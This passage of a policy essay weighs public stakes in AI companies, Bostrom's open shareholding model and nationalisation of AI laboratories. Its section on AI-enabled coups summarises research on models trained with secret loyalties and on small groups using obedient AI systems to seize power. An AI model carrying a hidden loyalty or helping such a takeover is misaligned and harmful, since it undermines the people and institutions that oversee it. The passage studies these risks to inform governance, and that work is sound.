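The fund would own no shares in the main foreign competitors. The bill's definition of an AI company does not require it to be American, but the Treasury has no practical way to make DeepSeek or Alibaba issue shares. If the commission slowed the American companies, Chinese developers might overtake them. The fund's shares would then probably lose value, so the government would have a financial reason to keep racing, in addition to its military ones.

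Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as private investors do. This would work against any plan to restrain foreign developers by refusing to sell them chips. Etzioni expects China, the European Union and the Gulf states to respond by taking stakes in their own AI companies. More of the competition between companies would then become competition between governments.

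In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a separate bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Unlike the fund, this bill would change who is allowed to build AI.

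If both bills passed, the pause would probably reduce the fund's value. If it halved share prices, each American would lose about $515 a year. Many people might gladly accept that loss for safer AI, but members of Congress would have to vote for a pause knowing it would cut their own voters' payments.

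## Smaller public stakes and open shareholding

Sam Altman agrees with Bernie Sanders that the public should own part of the AI companies, but he has suggested a 5% stake, a tenth of what Sanders wants. Hajdari reported that the two men met in June 2026 at Altman's request and did not reach a deal. A 5% stake would spread some of the income from AI and leave the companies' present managers in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would also leave them in charge, but he wants people and governments all over the world to buy shares in the companies that build AGI on the stock market.

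### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas for the arrival of superintelligence, including a "public wealth fund", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. People who own no shares would also benefit, which matters because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

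OpenAI did not specify who would pay for the fund. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and said it wanted policymakers and AI companies to settle the funding together. The critic Eryk Salvaggio noted in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) that the company was facing stronger competition and preparing to sell shares to the public when it presented itself as humanity's responsible guide.

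Altman proposed a more definite plan in a 2021 essay. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares into a fund for citizens. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own more than 5% of each company by the third year and 22% after ten years. It would take 28 years to reach half, the stake at which the Sanders bill starts.

Anthropic published a list of policy options in October 2025. One option was national funds with stakes in AI, meant for a future in which AI displaces many workers and most of the gains go to investors. Other options, such as retraining grants and a tax on the text that models generate, involved no public shareholding. Anthropic offered the options for research and debate and did not commit to any of them.

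### Five per cent of each company

Altman first raised the idea of a public stake with the Trump administration in early 2025. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June 2026 and described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies".

The Financial Times reported the size of the stake on 2 July. Altman and his colleagues had suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, according to Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. The plan might need an act of Congress. It could include Anthropic, Google and Meta, but nobody knew whether they would agree, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. OpenAI has reason to want them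 included, because the gift would take 5% of what its other shareholders own, and a rival that gave nothing could offer investors a better deal.

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value annually, as the Sanders bill would allow, each person would get about $6 a year.

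The payment grows if more companies join. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) at $7.7 trillion. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in those four companies plus Microsoft and Nvidia would be worth around $800 billion.

| Companies that give 5% | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
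|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at their November 2026 valuations | $138 billion | $6.9 billion | about $20 |
| Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | $385 billion | $19 billion | about $57 |
| The same four, Microsoft and Nvidia | $800 billion | $40 billion | about $118 |

The cash would be as hard to find as it would be for the Sanders fund. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

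Even the largest of these payouts would do little for people who lost their jobs. Prospect points out that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. If AI eliminated 1% of that, workers would lose $120 billion a year, three times the payout from all six companies. Companies whose products replaced so much labour would probably be worth far more than they are now, but their value would have to triple for the fund to cover that 1%.

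### What Alaska and Intel have in common with the plan

Alaska owns most of the land its oil comes from, and oil companies pay the state royalties. In 1976 voters amended the constitution so that at least a quarter of this money goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund's managers invest it in shares, bonds and property around the world. The legislature may spend the earnings but not the principal. Since 1982, when the first payment was $1,000, the state has paid part of the earnings to nearly every resident. Under a 2018 law, the legislature can draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, which it splits between these payments and public services.

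Those two uses compete. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. A national AI dividend would face the same pressure unless the law protected it better.

Alaska's fund also has far more money per person. It holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 residents, or over $100,000 each, compared with $125 each from 5% of OpenAI. It receives new royalties every year, whereas the AI companies would give only once. It has also spread its oil money across other investments, so a fall in the oil price does limited damage. An AI fund would have to sell much of its original stock to get the same protection.

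The American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is in some ways a closer precedent. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10% of the company, according to CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government paid $8.9 billion, but $5.7 billion of that was grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The other $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

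The Intel deal has been a very good investment. The stake rose to as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But the gain belongs to the Treasury, and the deal does not pass it on to citizens. The drop of a third also shows that a payment based on one company's shares would be unreliable.

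By late November 2026, the Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News, and Trump was musing about adding Nvidia. The 5% plan had not led to an announced deal with OpenAI or any other frontier model developer. That month, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the plan as something Altman had discussed in July.

Other governments prefer to offer companies money or computing power in exchange for shares. Britain launched a £500 million fund in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies. According to Kalash (2026) in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing power.

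### A cheap price for political protection

In June 2026, before the 5% report came out, Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models to comply with an export-control order, and the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model only to approved partners. Prospect suggests the fund may be best understood as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe".

Giving away a small stake would cost a company's owners little. If OpenAI's owners thought there was a 20% chance that Congress would take half the company, as Sanders wants, it would be worth giving away 5% to cut that chance to about 10%. Kalash similarly argues that heavy regulation, antitrust action or a forced break-up might each cost a company more than a small slice of its equity.

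In Altman's defence, he raised the idea more than a year before the disputes of June 2026. His motives also matter less if the law rules out favours in return. Kalash wants any public stake to come with a strict rule that the company gets no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no exemption from safety regulation. This would stop formal favours, but officials could still favour the company by not opening an investigation, which is much harder to detect.

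A 5% stake would reduce the conflict of interest that troubles critics of the Sanders bill but not eliminate it. To address what remains, Kalash proposes a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them, with limited or no voting rights.

Canada and Norway have such funds. The board of Canada's public pension fund chooses the fund's managers, and politicians can change its rules only with broad agreement among the provinces, according to the Hoover Institution. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, is widely considered the best governed in the world, though the country's parliament still argues about which companies the fund should exclude. The United States is far from having a fund like either. Congress did not approve Trump's purchases, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington had many dealmakers but no chief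 investment officer.

A fund without votes would also have no say over what the companies do, so it could not delay a dangerous model or insist on another safety test. Fortune (2026) observes that the companies would not necessarily be paying for the disruption they cause. Removing the votes reduces the conflict of interest but leaves the fund with less influence, and changing the size of the stake does not avoid that trade-off.

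Kalash would give the public some influence through contracts. A company that wanted public computing power, energy or research grants would have to offer something in return, such as cheap access for universities, safety testing, or copies of its safety documents held by a third party. This could work well for a young company like Sarvam, but Google needs much less from the government and could refuse.

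### From the common good principle to Open Global Investment

In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that set out the strong form of the race argument, Bostrom also proposed a "common good principle". It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought this allowed private profit. A company could satisfy the principle, for example, by promising that any profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to everyone. Such a promise was an early version of the windfall clause.

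Eleven years later Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, described a form of ownership that might suit such a project. His model has five elements:

- Companies that build AGI encourage people and institutions in many countries to buy their shares.
- Laws, treaties and the location of assets make it hard for any government to seize the companies.
- The companies strengthen their internal governance, for instance with more active boards.
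- They work within rules set by the host government, possibly in partnership with it.
- Countries add international agreements as far as these are useful and possible.

Bostrom presents this as an improved version of what already exists. His main example is an American "AGI Corp" whose shares might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes. One country's investors might own up to 20%. The company could put data centres in several countries, and a group of governments could hold digital keys to the American ones. If the US government seized the company and too many of those governments withheld their keys in response, those data centres would stop running.

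The model works with one AGI company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them. Several companies would compete much as they do now. If there were only one, the host government would have to hold back the company's rivals or let the company buy them.

### Why Bostrom prefers companies to a government project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. Bostrom fears that an AI project run the same way could give a few people extreme power. A private company would need approval from both its directors and the government to take a dangerous step, whereas a government laboratory would need only the government's approval. Private investors would also supply much of the money.

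Bostrom thinks a CERN for AI would be fairer to other countries, but it would be expensive and slow to set up, and its international staff would make secrets hard to keep. He thinks more highly of Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite communications network from the 1960s. Its members put in money and earned a return, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested and used the system. But the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network. Bostrom would also let private individuals invest, because rich and influential shareholders in many countries would then have a personal reason to defend the company's independence.

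Bostrom argues that owning shares in American companies would protect foreigners better than a treaty would. In 1943 and 1944 the United States agreed to share atomic technology with Britain, including after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law. But the Fifth Amendment protects foreign shareholders in American companies, who can sue for compensation. Bostrom's plan therefore relies partly on the same clause that endangers the Sanders bill.

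This protection is weaker in a crisis, when foreigners would need it most. Bostrom acknowledges that American law lets the government freeze foreign assets in an emergency. A Chinese investor who expected AGI to cause such an emergency would not pay much for a right to sue years later.

### Shares follow wealth

The most obvious objection to open shareholding is that people need money to buy shares. Anthropic's shares cost about $83 each at its listing, nearly a month's income for someone at the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of humanity would own none of it.

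He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. A national project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any would be more unequal, at about 0.96.

Open shareholding spreads ownership across more countries than the national project does, but concentrates it more heavily at the top. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger part of its shares. In the national project, 4.2% of humanity would share ownership equally, so no 1% of humanity could own more than about 24%. A fund that gave every person on Earth an equal stake would spread ownership more widely than either by any measure, though Bostrom doubts that the governments and investors who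 would have to pay for such a project would agree to it.

Bostrom also replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that governments could tax the profits. Both are possible, but poor countries' governments have little to invest, and most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based.

Readers raised other objections when the paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risks. One said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to an existential risk. He objected that the model would legitimise a vast fortune for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules,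 but that higher taxes on gains above a trillion dollars, for example, would be compatible with his model.

Another reader argued that the people who run a company can use it to benefit themselves at the expense of other shareholders, perhaps by building a superintelligence that favours them. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too, and that critics would have to show that companies are worse. This is a reasonable reply to someone who prefers a government laboratory, but it doesn't address the concerns of a small shareholder, who would lose out in either case. A third reader wanted AGI development to stop altogether, and Bostrom agreed that his model would not suit anyone with that aim.

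### Who owns the companies now

Bostrom says the world already resembles the model, so the current ownership of AI companies partly tests it. State funds have invested in these companies. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead OpenAI's financing round in March 2026. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round a month earlier, and Singapore's Temasek and the Qatar Investment Authority also took part.

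Public pension funds mostly own AI through large listed companies. CalPERS, which covers more than two million public employees and pensioners in California, holds shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI. Norway's fund has similar holdings. If it owns 1% of both Amazon and Alphabet, its indirect share of Anthropic is about 0.28%, worth roughly $4 billion at the listing price. That is about $750 per Norwegian, six times what 5% of OpenAI would be worth per American.

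So open shareholding carries income across borders, but mainly to countries that were already rich. The governments in these examples have oil money, large trade surpluses or decades of pension savings. Nigeria and Bangladesh, with about 400 million people between them, have no comparable funds.

Control has spread much less than income. Insiders still control Anthropic and OpenAI, and the founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes in those companies. Outside investors could not outvote the insiders even if they bought every share on offer in all four companies. Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, but his example allows founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, which would leave founders in control in much the same way.

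### Little effect on the race

A public stake of 5% would hardly change the incentives in the 2013 race model. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. If each company passes 5% of its prize to the public, and donation enmity is 0.4 as before, safety rises only to about 0.26 by Bova and colleagues' formula.

Open shareholding could do more if the rivals themselves bought the shares. Suppose Chinese investors own a share *t* of the American leader and Americans own none of the Chinese company. China then gets part of the prize even if it loses, so it accepts defeat as long as

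(1 − *e* + *t*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*,

and the leader's safety becomes *D*/(*e* − *t*). At Bostrom's suggested limit of 20%, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If China sees only an even chance that Washington would honour the shares, safety is 0.29. These figures also assume that whoever runs the Chinese project cares about the investors' gains, and that money can make up for military weakness.

Bostrom himself expects only a marginal effect, since rivals would still fear that Washington might deny them the best AI. American officials can also block large foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and they would probably be strictest with China. Friendlier states both invest in American AI companies and build their own models. For example, Abu Dhabi's government has a stake in OpenAI through MGX and also funds its own Falcon family of models.

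More investors might speed up the race, because a company that sells new shares can spend the money on chips. One LessWrong reader therefore suggested that governments buy only existing shares in large listed companies, so that the developers would receive no new money. American companies would still compete with each other either way, unless the government chose Bostrom's version with a single AGI company.

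Neither Altman nor Bostrom would rely on public shareholders to slow a company down. In Bostrom's model, that task falls to the company's directors and the host government. The US government has already shown that it can do this without owning shares. In June 2026 it used export controls and a White House request to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, though it held no shares in either company through the proposed fund.

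## Nationalising the laboratories

Nationalisation would go much further than the restrictions of June 2026, because the government would own the models and appoint the people who run the laboratories. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said that month that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories. According to Fortune, he had been warning other technology executives about nationalisation for six months.

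### Danger, market failure and China

In May 2026 Taimur Baig, the chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their case before disagreeing with it. Baig and Annett fear that someone could use advanced AI to disrupt power grids or design a lethal pathogen, and that whole economies will come to depend on a few companies' systems, giving those companies political power. They compare AI to nuclear technology and think it may deserve the same state control. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made the argument more bluntly in October. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

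In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that the two companies will ever make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and have free competitors close behind. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The computing infrastructure would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The new laboratories would try to make AI useful rather than pursue AGI.

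Investors had not given up by November, when Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). But opinion can change quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that prospective buyers' valuation of the company fell from up to $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares dropped sharply on 5 November.

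*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more a forecast than a proposal. He predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 to stay ahead of China. He thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, and thought the companies might join through defence contracts or a joint venture, without a formal seizure.

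By late November 2026 the government had not announced such a project. Aschenbrenner was right that security officials would become deeply involved at about this time, and his deadline has not passed. So far, though, these officials have tried to influence the companies from outside without changing who owns them.

### Opposite effects on the race

Aschenbrenner's project would pool American chips and researchers in order to go faster. He argued that a lead of a year or two over China would also give the United States time to make its AI safe. The 2013 race model partly supports him, because a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But if the project extends the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, and China sees a military programme and its enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. The lead would have to double to 0.4 to keep safety at 0.5.

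China might also start its own state project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that each government's decision will depend on how it perceives the risks and on sudden advances in AI. If the United States took over its labs to win the race, the risks would look greater to Beijing.

Baig and Annett want the state to contain a danger, which would give the state a reason to develop AI more slowly. Schneier and Sanders want to replace the companies' competing training runs with scientific cooperation, and to limit the computing used for training according to its cost and public benefit. Either plan could end the contest between the companies it covers. However, a government that took over only OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google, Meta and xAI in the race, and they could hire engineers who left the nationalised laboratories. The government would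 also need to take over the other laboratories or restrict what they may train.

If a government nationalised a laboratory for safety, a later government could also use it to race to build advanced AI first. The United States put its atomic industry under a civilian public commission in 1946. The country had about nine bombs that year and more than a thousand by 1953.

### Purchase, legislation and emergency powers

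The government could buy the companies if Congress provided the money. But buying every ordinary share in Anthropic would not give it control, because the founders and the trust would keep their special shares. OpenAI's foundation would likewise keep its right to appoint the directors. To gain control through a purchase, the government would therefore need the agreement of a small number of people who say they hold their power for the sake of humanity.

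Congress could instead pass a law that transfers the companies to the state. The Fifth Amendment requires a taking to be for a public use and the owners to receive just compensation, which normally means the market value at the time of the taking. Courts interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a development it hoped would create jobs. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* (2026) notes that AI, unlike the railways, involves speech, so the owners might also bring a First Amendment claim.

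The closest precedent for Schneier and Sanders's plan is Conrail. In the 1970s Congress used public money to combine Penn Central and several other bankrupt railways into a new company. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 because the old owners could sue if they received too little. Penn Central's estate got about $2.1 billion after years of argument over what its tracks and trains were worth. The government sold Conrail on the stock market in 1987, so nationalisation need not be permanent.

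A president who wanted to move quickly might try to nationalise the laboratories without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

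The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require private companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers. The original Act also let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A president could therefore use the Act to demand computing time or priority access to a model, but would have difficulty using it to take over a laboratory. It is less clear whether he could make a company train a model without its usual safeguards, since the company could argue that he was ordering a new product rather than an existing one.

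By none of these routes could the government make the engineers stay.

### What the two companies would cost

At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including options and other shares it has promised to issue, according to The National. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, The Paypers reported. Schneier and Sanders put the federal government's whole research and development budget at $200 billion a year.

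| Case | Price of both companies | Years of federal research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of existing shares | $2.52 trillion | 12.6 |
| Including Anthropic's options and promised shares | $3 trillion | 15 |
| The same, with a 30% premium to persuade owners to sell | $3.9 trillion | 19.5 |
| Existing shares after a 90% fall in value | $0.25 trillion | 1.3 |

The government would probably borrow the money. At an assumed interest rate of 4.5%, a debt of $3 trillion would cost $135 billion a year, about two thirds of the research budget. If the companies earned the profits investors expect, those profits could eventually cover the interest. But a public laboratory that charged low prices, or delayed its models for safety, would earn less, so the government would have paid the old shareholders for profits it did not intend to make.

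A public owner would also inherit the companies' contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors have already factored these bills into the share price, but they also expect customers to pay for what the computers produce. A public owner that paused development for a year would still owe rent on the chips.

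Waiting for a collapse, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would make nationalisation much cheaper. The shares would cost little, and a bankrupt company can ask a court to release it from its contracts, leaving suppliers to claim what they can alongside other creditors. But the state would have to wait for the market to fail, which might happen years after the models became dangerous. Baig and Annett's argument is most urgent if AI is extremely capable, in which case the companies are likely to be expensive.

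*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) rejects any rescue of the owners and would limit the cost of nationalisation by giving them only "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment rules this out unless the companies are worth that little. Paying so little would also hurt people who are not oligarchs, such as pensioners whose funds hold the shares.

### Control without ownership

Kalash argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, and that it usually starts with subsidies, export controls, government contracts and vetoes on national security grounds rather than with a seizure. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer similarly distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing.

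The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the most serious test of this claim. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. Instead, on 3 March 2026, he formally designated Anthropic a military supply chain risk, which bars its products from Pentagon contracts. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since the Act is for forcing companies to supply what the country needs, while the designation treats Claude as too risky to use.

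Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic was not hostile.

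Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Seventeen former security officials who support a rehearing warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor".

A government that can do this has real but limited influence over a company's policies. Anthropic did not give in, and its record listing went ahead while the designation was in force. The Pentagon lost a supplier without gaining any say over what Anthropic trains or sells to others.

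The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, gives the state even less control. The companies agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team check those controls, and to accept independent audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It could still gain some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

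On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, and that Clayton said it had agreed on a path for carrying out the accord. The charter reportedly raises the possibility of legally requiring laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and that Democrats think a task force cannot replace enforceable rules.

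None of this is nationalisation in the ordinary sense. The state has not acquired the models or the income from them, and it cannot appoint a director. Kalash's wider definition would also cover aircraft manufacturers and drug companies, which depend on government contracts or approvals but are plainly private. The government does have some power to stop a release, as the June export-control order showed. It gained that power, which matters for safety, without spending $3 trillion.

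### One government with the strongest AI

The strongest objection to nationalisation is that the most powerful AI could be more dangerous if one government held it than if several companies did. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do those people's work, a small group could seize power without them.

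Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him. Someone with access to the training process could build in a secret loyalty that persists when other people use the model. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The danger could come from company executives as well as politicians and generals, so private ownership does not by itself protect against it.

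Nationalisation would put advanced AI in the hands of a government that already commands the army and the police, whereas a company has no army and has to obey the police. It would also remove a company's ability to refuse the government. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers. The government would have ordered a state laboratory to help. Still, one company's refusal is a weak barrier if the government can buy from a competitor with fewer objections.

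With several owners, more people might also abuse their position. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each owner of the strongest AI has a 2% chance of trying to seize power. With four independent owners, the chance that at least one will try is almost 8%. Dividing control among four is therefore safer than having one owner only if the other three reduce an attempt's chance of success by about three quarters or more. This is plausible while the companies are only weeks or months apart in their progress, because the others could detect an attack and help resist it. It would be much less plausible if one company pulled far ahead.

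Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to help with a coup, independent checks for secret loyalties, and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several groups. A public laboratory could adopt all of these, and Congress could write them into law, but the people in charge of enforcing the rules would be those with the most to gain from ignoring them.

Supporters of public ownership reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's founders. Schneier and Sanders also want public models to be open and transparent, so that no official has exclusive access to them. That would greatly reduce the risk of a coup, but anyone could misuse a published model, and Baig and Annett want state control to keep dangerous systems out of the wrong hands. Their case therefore requires keeping the models secret, which makes the state more dangerous.

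Some critics on the left distrust the people who would be in charge. The think tank CEPR, for example, opposes even a public fund that holds AI shares, because it would give more power to Trump's loyalists. It thinks a state-run company can be managed honestly and competently, but rarely is. Nationalisation would give control of the models to the government that passed the law, and then to whoever won the next election.

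When CBS asked Dario Amodei in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he might, "to the right combination of governments". He feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about "handing over" Anthropic, but thought several elected governments might eventually share oversight or governance of AI.

Joint governance would make a coup harder if each member could block the others from misusing the models. It would also be slow. Amodei called it "the work of years", and the newsletter Obsolete objects that he also expects extremely powerful AI as early as 2027. It describes him as treating democratic control as "nice-to-have" while he builds the technology. Amodei has an obvious interest in a plan that leaves him in charge for several more years. This interest does not make his worry about a single government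 wrong, and people who dislike Anthropic have the same reason to share it.

### Would the state do it well?

Thierer mainly objects that governments are bad at discovering what works. Competing companies try many ideas, and customers' choices expose the failures. In a nationalised industry, officials would have to decide which technical approaches to develop and which uses to support. He thinks general regulation and broad taxes can deal with the problems of AI with less harm to innovation and free speech.

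Khanna similarly argues that because bureaucracies reward caution, a nationalised laboratory might produce safer AI but would very likely be slower and less capable. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's project and a serious concern for anyone who wants to win the race against China. People who want to slow the race, however, hope to achieve much of this, although patients, scientists and others would have to wait longer for useful AI.

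Khanna also argues that "AI" is too broad a target. Baig and Annett's case is strongest for the few frontier models that could cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for chips and data centres, where governments can use export controls and testing standards, and weaker still for the thousands of small companies that build applications. He also doubts the nuclear comparison, because models spread much more easily than uranium. Yet he concludes that the state should "hold the keys" to the few systems that could cause a catastrophe. Baig and Annett proposed nationalising only parts of the industry, so they and Khanna disagree less about frontier models than the word "nationalisation" suggests.

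Schneier and Sanders answer the charge of incompetence with the American record in spaceflight and nuclear power, which is mixed. NASA put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, but its inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first launches of its new Moon rocket and capsule would cost $4.1 billion. Public projects seem to do best with a single clear objective and plenty of money. Making AI reliably safe might be such an objective, although nobody yet knows how to tell when it has been achieved. Running a chatbot for millions of customers with different needs is further from what national laboratories usually do.

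Pay would be a more immediate problem. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service, where most pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year, and accept that some employees would leave. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories avoid this limit because contractors run them and employ the staff. A contractor could run a public AI laboratory too, but then a private organisation would again hold most of the practical knowledge.

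Schneier and Sanders also point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already run public AI laboratories. Those countries started their own, so they had no shareholders to compensate and did not have to persuade a company's engineers to stay.

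## Publicly built models: the case of Apertus

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model that anyone may download, change and build into a product free of charge. If public bodies can build models that people want to use, governments could widen access to AI without buying, taxing or seizing a company.

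### How the Swiss built it

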